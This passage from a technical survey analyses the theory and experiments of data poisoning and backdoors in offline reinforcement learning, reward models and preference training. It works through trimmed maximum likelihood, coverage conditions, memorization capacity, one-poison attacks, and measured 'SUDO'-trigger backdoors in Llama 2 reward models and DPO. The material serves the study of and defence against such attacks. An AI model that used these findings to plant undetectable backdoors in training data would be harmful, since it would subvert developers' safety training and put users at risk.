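The experiments in the same paper estimate the weights from the disagreement among ten neural networks. The comparison on three simulated walking and running tasks with corrupted rewards or dynamics covers only average return, which was 2,213 for the method with the weights and 1,084 without them.

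Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, go back to linear models but allow more features than log entries, provided only s of the features matter. They find that penalising every state and action separately is too pessimistic here because the learner doesn't know which s features matter. Each penalty has to allow for the worst choice of features for that state and action, and the sum of the penalties becomes too large to be useful.

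Value iteration needs those separate penalties because it chooses actions after fixing the scores, so it tends to choose actions whose scores are too high. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy first and then computes a cautious estimate of that policy's value. The estimate only has to be a lower bound at the initial state and may be too high at any other, so this method guarantees less about individual states than value iteration does. Its best bound also depends on a regression that is intractable in general.

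The table gives the tampering term of each upper bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues scale the total reward of a run to at most 1, while the other papers allow a reward of up to 1 per step.

| Result | What the log must cover | Tampering term | Loss it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | every feature direction (ξ) | H³ε/ξ | average over starting states |
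| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | what the comparison policy visits (κ) | H²d√(κε) | average over starting states |
| Ye and colleagues | every difference between candidate functions (C) | ζ/(nC) | expected loss from each starting state |
| Tran and colleagues, partial coverage | what the optimal policy visits (κ), for s relevant features | H³√(sκε) | expected loss from one fixed starting state |

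Even the bound for each starting state averages over the rest of the run, so it can still miss a trigger that appears halfway through. *COPA* (2022) instead considers each decision separately. It trains many policies on separate parts of the log and has them vote on the action. The vote count at a given state shows how many training examples could be altered without changing the action there.

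## Corruption-robust learning from human preferences: what full coverage guarantees

Preference data record choices, not rewards, so a learner must infer a reward function from the comparisons before it can plan. Mandal and colleagues make both steps robust and bound the suboptimality gap. That bound permits a backdoor with a rare trigger, by the replacement argument. But when the comparisons cover every feature direction, their proof also bounds the error of the inferred reward on every input, triggered or not. This exception is important, but its coverage requirement excludes most of the triggers an attacker would choose.

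### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Mandal and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in known features. A trajectory τ with feature vector φ(τ) has total reward θ*·φ(τ), where θ* is the vector of unknown true weights. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so each pair of trajectories enters the calculation through its feature difference, x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀).

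Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the weights with the lowest total penalty over all pairs. The trimmed version may disregard a share ε of the pairs. It picks the weights and the disregarded pairs together, so that the penalty on the remaining pairs is as low as possible. The idea is that false pairs fit badly and drop out. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between two easier problems:

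1. Set all weights to zero.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of the pairs with the lowest penalties under the current weights.
3. Fit new weights to the pairs just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit improves by less than ε².

This procedure can stop before reaching the best solution, but Mandal and colleagues' bound only requires it to reach weights θ̂ from which a small step towards θ* would barely improve the fit.

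Trimming is enough to handle false labels, but an adversary who also rewrites the texts can create extreme feature vectors. The algorithm therefore first rescales the features so that they vary about equally in every direction, then removes pairs unusually far from the rest.

### Three assumptions about coverage

The strongest assumption, uniform coverage, requires the average of (v·x)² over clean pairs to be at least ξL for every unit vector v, where L is the greatest length of any φ(τ). As with logs of rewards, ξ measures coverage, but here it measures coverage of differences between trajectories. The algorithm then treats θ̂ as the true weights and passes the resulting rewards to the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues. The gap grows like ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which is nearly linear in ε. The second factor is about 8.5 when ε is 1% and 41 when ε is one in a million.

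Without uniform coverage, θ̂ may be far from θ* in directions that the data hardly cover, but both still fit the data about equally well. If the dataset is large, their average penalties differ by at most about 6εH√d, where H is the horizon and d is the number of features per step. The algorithm therefore builds a confidence set of all weights whose average penalty is within this bound of θ̂'s. With high probability, the set contains θ*.

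The next step, which Mandal and colleagues call pessimistic planning, searches the set for the weights under which the best policy gains the least reward over a fixed reference policy. The algorithm returns the best policy for those weights. It has to subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

This search is a convex problem, since the best achievable reward is the largest of many linear functions of the weights. Gradient descent can solve it, given the slope of the best achievable reward with respect to the weights. Zhang and colleagues' method returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but not this slope. Mandal and colleagues estimate the slope by perturbing the weights at random and running the method again. The method's value estimates are off by about √ε, and the final bound depends on the square root of this error, so the gap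 grows like ε^(1/4). This result requires a finite relative condition number κ, now defined for feature differences.

A new reinforcement learning method in the same paper also returns the average features under the best policy, which are exactly the slope. It improves the rate to √ε but needs a bounded generalised coverage ratio ν. In a table of states and actions with H = 1, ν is roughly the sum over all state-action pairs of (policy's visit frequency / logged data's visit frequency)², whereas κ is roughly the largest single ratio. Using the slope also takes less computation. With ten features, H = 1 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, random perturbation needs about 10¹¹ runs of the reinforcement learning method, while the version with slopes needs at most about a hundred when ν is at least 1.

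The fourth root of ε is about three times its square root at ε = 1% and ten times its square root at ε = 0.01%.

### A bound that covers triggered inputs

Theorems for all three assumptions bound an average. Under uniform coverage, however, the proof goes through a stronger statement about the weights themselves. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C₁ · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

where C₁ is an unspecified constant. Call the right-hand side Δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a weighted sum cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector, so for every trajectory τ

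|θ̂·φ(τ) − θ*·φ(τ)| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ · ‖φ(τ)‖ ≤ L·Δ

The bound involves no probability over inputs, so it holds for any prompt whose features have length at most L, even one that users rarely or never type.

For single answers, this also protects the policy. Suppose the policy always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. The estimate can undervalue the best answer and overvalue the chosen one by at most LΔ each, so the policy loses at most 2LΔ on any prompt. With L = 1 and Δ = 0.02, that is 0.04. The spoiled policy from the replacement argument, which loses a full point on triggered prompts, would satisfy the theorem about the average but violate this bound. In longer tasks, planning adds its own error, which Zhang and colleagues' proof also bounds at every state and action under full coverage.

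The size of Δ is less certain than its form. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) report an error in Mandal and colleagues' proof and argue that the correct bound has an extra factor, 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Such a factor arises because people almost always choose the better answer whether it leads by ten points or twelve, so their labels hardly distinguish the two cases. A version of Mandal and colleagues' paper dated July 2026 contains an exponential factor, exp(2L). Its proof assumes that every predicted difference between two rewards is at most L, but the algorithm allows weight vectors of length √(Hd), for which the difference could reach L√(Hd). The true constant may therefore be larger than the stated one.

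An every-input bound exists even without that proof. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar bound on the weights, of order ε/(γξ), for an adversary who can change only labels. Without privacy noise on the labels, their estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with no trimming. So in the linear case, when the adversary changes only labels, standard training already has an every-input bound under full coverage.

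### How common the trigger has to be

Whether full coverage is plausible depends on how a trigger can influence a reward model. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as "contains the string", has the same value for both and cancels in x. To score German answers higher when the string is present, the model needs a feature that combines the trigger with the response, such as "contains the string and the answer is in German".

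The following calculation is not in the paper. Let v be the direction of such a combined feature, and suppose that it is zero whenever the trigger is absent. Suppose also that the prompts in the clean comparisons come from D, so that a share p of them carry the trigger. On all other pairs v·x = 0. On triggered pairs |v·x| is at most 2L, because x is the difference of two vectors of length at most L. Therefore

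average of (v·x)² ≤ 4L²p

Uniform coverage requires this average to be at least ξL, and the theorem requires ξ ≥ 5ε. Together they give

p ≥ ξ/(4L) ≥ 5ε/(4L)

With L = 1 and ε = 1%, the theorem applies only if at least 1.25% of ordinary prompts contain the trigger. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the adversary could then corrupt 1,000 pairs, and at least 1,250 clean pairs would have to record people's preferences when the trigger is present. The theorem doesn't cover a rarer trigger with its own feature. For p = 10⁻⁹, it would apply only if the adversary could corrupt less than one pair in a billion.

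The actual requirement is usually stricter. One lemma behind the theorem uses L for the greatest length of x instead of φ(τ), which raises the threshold to 5ε/L. The proof also requires ξ to be at least about ε·log(1/ε), which exceeds 5ε when ε is below 0.7%. Near the threshold, the bound is too loose to be useful. For example, with C₁ = 1, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻⁵ (ten corrupted pairs in a million), keeping the reward error on every trajectory below 0.1 requires ξ to be at least 0.03, so at least 7,600 of the million clean pairs must contain the trigger.

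Coverage also limits the number of features, as it does with logs of rewards. Because x has length at most 2L, ξ cannot exceed 4L/(Hd). If the reward is linear in 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model, and L = H = 1, then the condition ξ ≥ 5ε fails once the adversary controls about 200 pairs in a million.

If a model has no separate feature for the trigger, the string may still affect the features that the model uses for ordinary text. Uniform coverage can then hold even if the string is extremely rare, and when it does, poisoning cannot change the triggered answers alone. Let u be the difference between the poisoned weights and the true ones. Over the clean pairs, the average of (u·x)² is at least ξL‖u‖², and on any single pair |u·x| is at most 2L‖u‖. So the change on a triggered pair is at most 2√(L/ξ) times the root-mean-square change on clean pairs. With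 L = 1 and ξ = 0.05, this factor is about 9. To erase a two-point lead on triggered prompts, an adversary would have to shift ordinary comparisons by about 0.22 points, which hurts ordinary performance and makes the attack easier to notice.

Full coverage therefore prevents a backdoor either because many honest comparisons contain the trigger or because the model cannot treat triggered prompts separately.

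### Trimming can keep the poisoned pairs

When the trigger is too rare for the theorem to cover, trimming may not discard the false pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each comparing an English answer with a German one to the same English prompt, and ε = 1%. In the 990 honest pairs, the English answer is truly two points better, so annotators prefer it in about 872 pairs and the German one in about 118. The adversary's ten pairs contain a string that appears in no honest prompt, and their labels all favour German.

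Under the true weights, a label for English has a penalty of 0.127 and a label for German has a penalty of 2.127. The ten poisoned pairs are therefore no more surprising than the 118 honest pairs in which someone preferred the German answer. If trimming happened to remove exactly the ten poisoned pairs, the total penalty on the remaining pairs would be about 361.7.

Now suppose the model gives German answers four extra points when the string is present. German then leads by two points on the poisoned pairs, so each has a penalty of only 0.127. Trimming can instead exclude ten honest pairs that favour German. The total penalty falls to about 341.7, so the backdoored model has the higher trimmed likelihood. The alternating procedure aggravates the problem, because once a fit has learned the trigger, it assigns the poisoned pairs a high likelihood and the next round keeps them.

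The result changes when honest comparisons also contain the trigger. Suppose 50 of the 990 honest prompts contain the string, and annotators prefer English in 44 of them and German in 6. The data now contain 60 triggered pairs, of which 16 favour German, and the best extra score for German is about one point. The 44 honest labels for English limit the damage, so English still leads by a point when the string is present. Trimming again removes none of the poisoned pairs and discards surprising honest pairs from elsewhere.

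This example covers only trimming. Mandal and colleagues' full procedure first rescales and filters the features, and the filter may flag ten pairs as outliers if they share a feature absent from the rest of the data. But their theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch them, because a trigger absent from the clean data violates the coverage assumption.

The confidence set does not remove the backdoor either. In the example with no honest triggered pairs, the true weights and the backdoored weights differ in average penalty by about 0.02. The slack is 6εH√d, which is at least 0.06, so the set contains both. Pessimistic planning then searches within this slack for the weights that most reduce the policy's expected advantage. Lowering the trigger's weight uses slack because the poisoned pairs then fit worse, and it reduces the expected advantage only in proportion to p. Using the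 same slack to change the scores of ordinary answers reduces it far more. If p is negligible and the search uses all the slack, the trigger's weight stays close to the value that best fits the poisoned labels, and the policy answers in German when the string is present. This argument also goes beyond the paper. Zhang and colleagues' penalty differs because it applies to each state separately and can therefore be large at a rare one.

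### Later theorems for preference data

The analysis by Zhou and colleagues covers single answers and two training methods: RLHF with a separate reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable. They show that under linear assumptions both methods reduce to estimating the weights of a logistic regression. Their adversary can inspect the data and change the labels of up to a share ε of the pairs, but it cannot edit the texts, so it can plant a backdoor only on a trigger that honest prompts already contain. If less than a share ε of the prompts contain the trigger, the adversary can relabel every pair that contains it.

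Under weaker coverage, they bound the gap at a rate of √ε, compared with ε^(1/4) for Mandal and colleagues under a similar assumption. Their proof still gives some information about each input, because its bound on the error in the weights is looser in directions with less data. For a feature that appears only with the trigger, the error bound is at least of order √(ε/(p + λ)), where λ is a small term that shrinks as the dataset grows. This bound is uninformative when p + λ is below ε, so the threshold for p is again close to the corruption fraction.

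The same work also considers a private setting, in which each annotator flips a label with probability 1/(1 + e^η) before handing it over. The privacy parameter η limits how much the true label can affect the released one. The learner corrects for the random flips by scaling the labels up by (e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1), which is about 2.2 at η = 1. The corruption term in the bound grows by the same factor if the adversary acts after the flipping, because the correction also magnifies the false labels, but not if the adversary acts before it.

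*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* uses the trimmed estimator once for each agent. It bounds the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With uniform coverage, the confidence set is a ball around the estimated weights, and the algorithm computes the highest and lowest reward that the ball allows for every state and combination of actions. The algorithm therefore relies on the every-input bound, which again requires coverage of at least 5ε. The constant includes a factor of e^H, about 500 million for H = 20. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the rate is √ε, and the estimated weights need only explain the data about as well as the true ones.

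All these results assume linear rewards. *SquareχPO*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, allows general classes of policies, including neural networks. It replaces the usual loss in a DPO variant with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The usual loss for a label that contradicts a ten-point lead is about 10, and it grows without limit as the lead grows. The squared difference never exceeds 1, so a single false label can do less damage. The gap grows like √ε, and the data need to cover only the answers that the comparison policy gives. The theorem bounds the expected gap over prompts, but not the reward error for a given prompt.

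The adversary in *SquareχPO* is also much weaker. Each label independently has a probability ε of coming from a distribution that the adversary chooses. Mandal and colleagues use the same name, Huber contamination, for an adversary that picks which pairs to rewrite. If 200 of 100,000 prompts contain the trigger and ε = 1%, an adversary that picks its targets can corrupt all 200, while random corruption would reach only about two. Because the *SquareχPO* adversary can neither add a trigger to a prompt nor concentrate its corruption on prompts that contain one, a theorem about it implies little about backdoor attacks.

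One assumption in *SquareχPO* restricts the policy on every prompt. It bounds differences in implied reward by V, which, together with the regularisation strength β, limits how far the policy can drift from a reference policy. This implies, though the paper does not state it, that no policy in the class can make an answer more than 1 + V/β times as likely as the reference policy does. With V = 1 and β = 0.01, an answer with reference probability one in a million stays below about one in ten thousand, whatever the trigger. But if the reference policy already answers in German 2% of the time, the limit allows a trigger to raise this to 100%.

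| Result | Model | What the adversary may change | Required coverage | Rate in ε | Bound for every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, uniform coverage | linear reward | texts and labels of chosen pairs | every feature direction | nearly ε | yes |
| Mandal and colleagues, condition number | linear reward | texts and labels of chosen pairs | what the comparison policy does (κ) | ε^(1/4) | no |
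| Mandal and colleagues, coverage ratio | linear reward | texts and labels of chosen pairs | κ and ν | √ε | no |
| Zhou and colleagues, uniform coverage | linear reward | labels of chosen pairs | every feature direction | ε | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, weaker coverage | linear reward or log-linear policy | labels of chosen pairs | what the comparison policy does; for DPO, what any policy does | √ε | uninformative for triggers rarer than about ε |
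| *SquareχPO* | general policy class | random labels | answers of the comparison policy | √ε | only on drift from the reference policy |
| *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, uniform coverage | linear rewards, several agents | texts and labels of chosen pairs | every feature direction | nearly ε | yes |
| The same work, weaker coverage | linear rewards, several agents | texts and labels of chosen pairs | an equilibrium and single-agent deviations | √ε | no |

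### Beyond linear rewards

The multi-agent paper gives two reasons for staying with linear models. First, Ye and colleagues measure corruption by how much it shifts the targets in value estimation, and preference data contain no rewards from which to compute those targets. Second, there appears to be no method for robust maximum likelihood beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Mandal and colleagues expect that their method for uniform coverage could extend to general function classes, but they know of no comparable results for weaker coverage. They tested their algorithms on a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

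For a general class, a bound on every input would need another condition in place of uniform coverage. The natural candidate is the condition behind Ye and colleagues' constant C, applied to preference pairs. It requires any difference between two reward functions in the class to show up in the clean data. If a theorem then bounds the average squared error by a multiple of ε, the error on any pair is at most of order √(ε/C). In the linear case, uniform coverage guarantees this condition with C = ξ/(4L).

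As in Ye and colleagues' setting, C is at most p if the network is flexible enough to treat triggered prompts separately, so this bound would also be uninformative for triggers rarer than ε. The exception carries over only if the reward model's capacity is too limited for it to change its behaviour on rare inputs alone.

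## Memorization capacity: when a model has room for a backdoor

Full coverage can prevent a backdoor because it leaves a linear reward model no freedom to treat triggered prompts separately. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom with a number they call memorization capacity. They prove that, under their assumptions, a backdoor attack can succeed exactly when this number is above zero. Their theorems concern binary classifiers, so they apply more directly to a reward model, which learns from binary labels, than to a policy.

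### Patches that leave the true label alone

A patch function takes an input and returns a modified one, such as an email with an invisible character added. Manoj and Blum require that the patch leave the true label of clean inputs unchanged; for example, spam with an invisible character added is still spam. Without this condition, an attacker could "patch" a spam email by replacing it with a genuine message, and the filter would be right to accept it.

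The attacker picks a target label, say "legitimate", then patches random spam emails, labels them "legitimate" and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if the learned filter accepts nearly all patched spam and still works on ordinary mail, no matter how many clean emails the learner collects.

The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, so it picks any classifier in its class with the fewest errors on the training data. The clean labels are error-free, so some classifier in the class labels every clean email correctly.

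### A backdoor in three dimensions

Suppose a filter counts the words typical of ordinary mail, the words typical of spam, and the invisible characters in each email. It accepts the email if a weighted sum of the three counts is positive. The true rule has weights (1, −1, 0). Clean emails never contain invisible characters, so they all lie in a plane, which has dimension s = 2 in a space of dimension d = 3. The patch adds the vector (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to that plane.

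If clean scores lie between −5 and 5, Manoj and Blum's construction keeps the true weights and gives the unused feature a weight of 10, twice the largest clean score.

| Email | Counts | Score with (1, −1, 0) | Score with (1, −1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | (4, 1, 0) | 3, accepted | 3, accepted |
| Spam | (1, 4, 0) | −3, rejected | −3, rejected |
| Patched spam | (1, 4, 1) | −3, rejected | 7, accepted |

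On clean emails the third weight multiplies zero, so neither filter makes errors and no test on clean mail can distinguish them. Even the most obvious spam, with a score of −5, gets through once the patch is added.

Clean training data would leave the third weight undetermined, but poisoned emails constrain it. If the first two weights are 1 and −1, an email that scored −5 before it was patched forces the third weight above 5.

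The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. When d is much larger than s, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the clean data. With s = 50 and d = 10,000, only about 7% of a random trigger's length lies in the clean data's subspace. The attack works if the part in the subspace is shorter than the margin (the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean input), because the trigger then cannot change an input's true label.

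### Counting the sets a model can memorize

The memorization capacity of a class of classifiers is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the class can memorize. It can memorize k sets if, for all 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, it contains a classifier that produces those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1.

In the spam example, setting the third weight to 10 accepts all patched spam and setting it to −10 rejects all of it, so the capacity is at least 1. For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least d − s, one for each unused direction. It can't exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, because taking one point from each memorized set gives a set of points with this property.

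By the first theorem, a successful attack exists if, for some allowed patch, the model class can memorize the set of inputs produced by applying that patch to every input in the non-target class. If the model class has memorization capacity k over these patched sets, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The second theorem is the converse, that no attack succeeds if the class cannot memorize any such set. Suppose an attack did succeed. If patched inputs had positive probability under D, the backdoored filter would mislabel some clean inputs, and its clean error could not be made arbitrarily small. Patched inputs must therefore have probability zero. The true rule and the backdoored filter give them opposite labels, so the class can memorize them, which contradicts the assumption.

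Linear classifiers have zero memorization capacity when clean data fill a convex region in every direction. For example, if points are spread evenly over a disc and a line through the centre separates the classes, any other line through the centre misclassifies the clean data in two wedges. No other linear classifier is correct on all clean inputs, so there is no room for a backdoor.

Even when the data fill the input space, a more flexible class can still memorize a backdoor. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches twice, and the learner may use up to ten switches. Changing the label at an isolated point takes two switches, so the eight spare switches let the learner memorize at least four points, each with probability zero.

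Zero capacity also leaves room for backdoors that cause rare errors on clean data, because the definition counts only backdoors that cause none. The following calculation is not in the paper. On the disc, a line tilted by a billionth of a full turn disagrees with the true line on two equal wedges that together cover two billionths of the area. If an attacker can patch inputs into one of those wedges, the trigger probability p is 10⁻⁹. Enough clean data will eventually reveal the tilt, but a million clean examples would almost certainly include no point in either wedge, just as a million prompts would almost certainly not include a string that occurs once in a billion prompts.

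### Number and share of poisoned examples

For an attack that may fail on a share a of patched inputs, Manoj and Blum show that it suffices to add a number of poisoned examples of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / a

where V is the VC dimension and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. In the spam example V = 3. With a = 1% and δ = 5%, and ignoring constants, the attacker needs about 600 emails. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula. Those 600 emails are about 0.6% of a training set with 100,000 clean emails and 0.00006% of one with a billion, so the corruption fraction ε can shrink towards zero. Extra clean emails don't help the learner, because they place no constraint on the third weight.

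The formula can still require many poisoned examples, about 100,000 for a model with a thousand features. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough. The paper's linear classifier is trained to minimise half the squared length of the weight vector plus C times the total hinge loss, which penalises every example whose score is not at least 1 on the correct side.

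Suppose the trigger in the spam filter is perpendicular to the clean data. With C = 1, adding one poisoned point, (0, 0, 2), labelled "legitimate", leaves the first two weights unchanged and sets the third to 0.5, just enough to give the poisoned point a score of 1. If clean scores lie between −5 and 5, adding ten invisible characters, five times as many as in the poisoned example, gets any email accepted. Peinemann and colleagues also cover random directions and neural networks, under further conditions. They don't study whether a defender could spot the poisoned example, which would be conspicuous here because it contains only invisible characters.

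A larger trigger in training can weaken this attack. At (0, 0, 10) the third weight needs to be only 0.1, so a trigger of fixed size has a fifth of the effect when used after training. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of regularised linear models, attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in training. The same pattern also appeared in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with 5% of its training images poisoned.

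The share of poison matters again if clean data vary along the trigger's direction. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, study linear regression on random inputs that vary equally in every direction. With a negligible weight penalty, the model's average output on triggered inputs is

2α²ε / (1 + α²ε)

where α is the strength of the trigger and the attacker wants an output above zero. At α = 3, this is about 0.17 when ε is 1% and 0.018 when ε is 0.1%, so a tenth of the poison has roughly a tenth of the effect. Here each clean example has some random value along the trigger's direction, so clean data do constrain the weight that the attacker wants to change. Flynn and colleagues find that the most damaging direction is the one in which clean data vary least. The perpendicular patch is the extreme case, with no variation at all, and a string that ordinary users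 never type resembles it.

The data in both these analyses fill the whole space, so a linear classifier has zero memorization capacity, yet attacks still work. The second theorem doesn't apply because no linear classifier labels the clean data perfectly. Training fits the poisoned data even though this slightly increases the error on clean data.

### Detecting and removing poison

A learner that enforces a margin may be unable to fit poisoned data. Let γ be the largest margin that any weights achieve on clean data, and suppose that patches have length at most γ. The learner must score every training example at least 1 on the side given by its label, using a weight vector of length at most 1/γ. To move a spam email's score from −1 to 1, the patch must add 2, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. Manoj and Blum prove that once the dataset contains enough clean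 and poisoned examples, no weight vector within the limit fits all of it. Setting the limit requires knowing γ, and the result doesn't cover longer patches.

Adversarial training is a more general test. The learner finds the allowed patch that causes the largest error on each training example and minimises the average of these errors, called the robust loss. To keep this loss low, the classifier must label clean spam as "spam" under every allowed patch, which contradicts the poisoned labels. With enough clean data, the learner either reaches a low robust loss and has a classifier that resists the backdoor, or gets a high loss and rejects the dataset. The theorem assumes that the learner knows all the allowed patches and can find the exact minimum, and that the robust loss has finite VC dimension.

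Manoj and Blum tried an approximate version on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a faint "X" in the corner as the trigger and "0" as the target label. After standard training with 5% poison, the network misread 1% of clean test images but classified every triggered image as a zero. With adversarial training, the backdoor succeeded at most 1% of the time for up to 20% poison, and 5% of the time for 30% poison. The robust loss on the training data rose from 0.09 without poison to 0.13 at 5% and 0.41 at 30%. If the increase stays roughly proportional, 0.5% poison would add less than 0.01 to the loss, which a developer would struggle to notice.

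Under similar assumptions, filtering out poison and learning robustly are nearly equivalent problems. If an algorithm removes enough poison while keeping almost all clean examples, adversarial training on the remainder gives a robust classifier. This implication holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned.

Conversely, a learner that produces robust classifiers from poisoned data can be used to remove the poisoned examples. The procedure randomly splits the dataset into two halves, trains a classifier on each, and deletes every example that the classifier from the other half gets wrong. A robust classifier still labels patched spam as spam, so its prediction differs from the false label and the procedure deletes the example. The proof allows up to a sixth of the data to be poisoned and requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual share. Trimmed maximum likelihood lacks this safeguard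 because it evaluates preference pairs with a model fitted to those same pairs.

### How much carries over to language models

Appending a meaningless string to a prompt normally doesn't change which of two answers is better, so it qualifies as a patch for preference data. A large reward model can recognise the string and respond to it. Its memorization capacity is therefore almost certainly above zero, so the theorem that rules out attacks at zero capacity gives no protection.

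The theorem guaranteeing a successful attack applies less well to reward models. Preference labels contain errors, so a reward model that fits every label has also memorized honest mistakes, and a nonzero training loss is no longer a sign of poisoning.

Developers also don't run empirical risk minimisation in the theorem's sense. They use gradient descent, which may stop well short of the fewest possible errors and may favour some classifiers over others that fit the data equally well. Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise, so their results don't automatically cover deep learning. For a network with a billion parameters, the formula would give a number of poisoned examples larger than any preference dataset contains. This is not reassuring, because that number is sufficient rather than necessary, and experimental attacks on language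 models have succeeded with far fewer.

The defences are even harder to transfer to text. An image defender can consider only small pixel changes, but a text defender would have to search over every string that leaves the better answer unchanged. A chapter of Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), returns to the framework and again uses MNIST for its numerical trials.

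The theorems also apply only to a single classifier. They don't show whether a policy learns the reward model's backdoor, and the policy may see few or no triggered prompts during training.

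## Poisoned preference data in language models: results with and without the trigger

The classifier theorems leave open whether a policy picks up a backdoor from its reward model, but experiments can test this. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr measured the backdoor separately in the reward model and the policy. They used two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 conversations in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. They added the "SUDO" trigger to a random share of the conversations and swapped their labels. The smallest attack altered 212 conversations, or 0.5% (one list in the paper prints 0.05%).

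### The reward model

The test set held about 2,200 further pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the less harmful answer higher. Rando and Tramèr measured it on the original prompts and again with the trigger added to every prompt.

| Share poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
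| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two model sizes, 0.5% poison cuts accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, and 4% poison cuts it to roughly 30%. Accuracy without the trigger barely changes, even at 10% poison. At 0.5%, the reward model already prefers the more harmful answer in most triggered pairs. If the 7B model reversed every judgement it makes on clean prompts, it would score about 26%. The reversal is nearly complete at 5% poison, which explains why doubling the poison to 10% lowers accuracy so little.

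The poisoning rate mattered more than the choice of trigger or of which conversations to poison. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, gave similar results. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only conversations about murder, worked somewhat less well than random poisoning at a rate of 0.5% and about as well at 5%.

### If one prompt in a million contains the trigger

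The following calculation is not in the paper. Take the 7B reward model with 0.5% poison, and suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, so p = 10⁻⁶. Its average accuracy on ordinary prompts is then

0.999999 × 74.5% + 0.000001 × 42.5% = 74.499968%

The backdoor lowers average accuracy by 0.000032 percentage points. With 2,200 test pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.9 points, some 29,000 times as large as that drop. Shrinking the standard error to the size of the drop would take nearly two trillion pairs. The poisoned model scored 1.4 points higher on clean prompts than the unpoisoned one, probably by chance. A developer choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the backdoor.

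### From the reward model to the chatbot

In the second stage, Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned 7B reward models to train chatbots of both sizes by reinforcement learning. They assumed that developers reuse the prompts from the preference data, so some of the prompts in this training contained the trigger. They then tested the chatbots on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model.

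The backdoor was much harder to plant here. With random poisoning and one pass over the prompts, it appeared only when at least 5% of the conversations were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for both model sizes. When the attack succeeded, the trigger also elicited harmful answers on topics absent from the training prompts, while the average score on clean prompts held steady.

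Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is surprisingly robust to small amounts of poison, and they consider a 5% share probably impractical for an attacker. They suggest that RLHF is robust because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among annotators. A rare trigger also gives the policy few training examples. At 0.5% poison, only one training prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the policy must produce a harmful answer to that prompt before the reward model can reinforce it.

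The 5% threshold is not a safe limit. It fell to 3% when training made two passes over the prompts or when the attack targeted only murder, although that second backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. The adversary in the theorems is also stronger than this simulated annotator. However, the experiments assumed that nobody checks the labels, and a developer who used fresh prompts for the second stage might never show the policy the trigger.

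### Without a separate reward model

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a backdoor has to persist through only one training stage. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO using the same Anthropic data and three models of about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They compared random poisoning with poisoning the conversations where an unpoisoned copy of the model most strongly favours the honest choice.

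GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts averaged 2.3 with 0.5% random poison and 3.4 with 0.5% selected poison. Random poison had to make up 4% of the data to reach 3.4. After only two passes, the average with 0.5% selected poison was 2.1, barely higher than with random poison.

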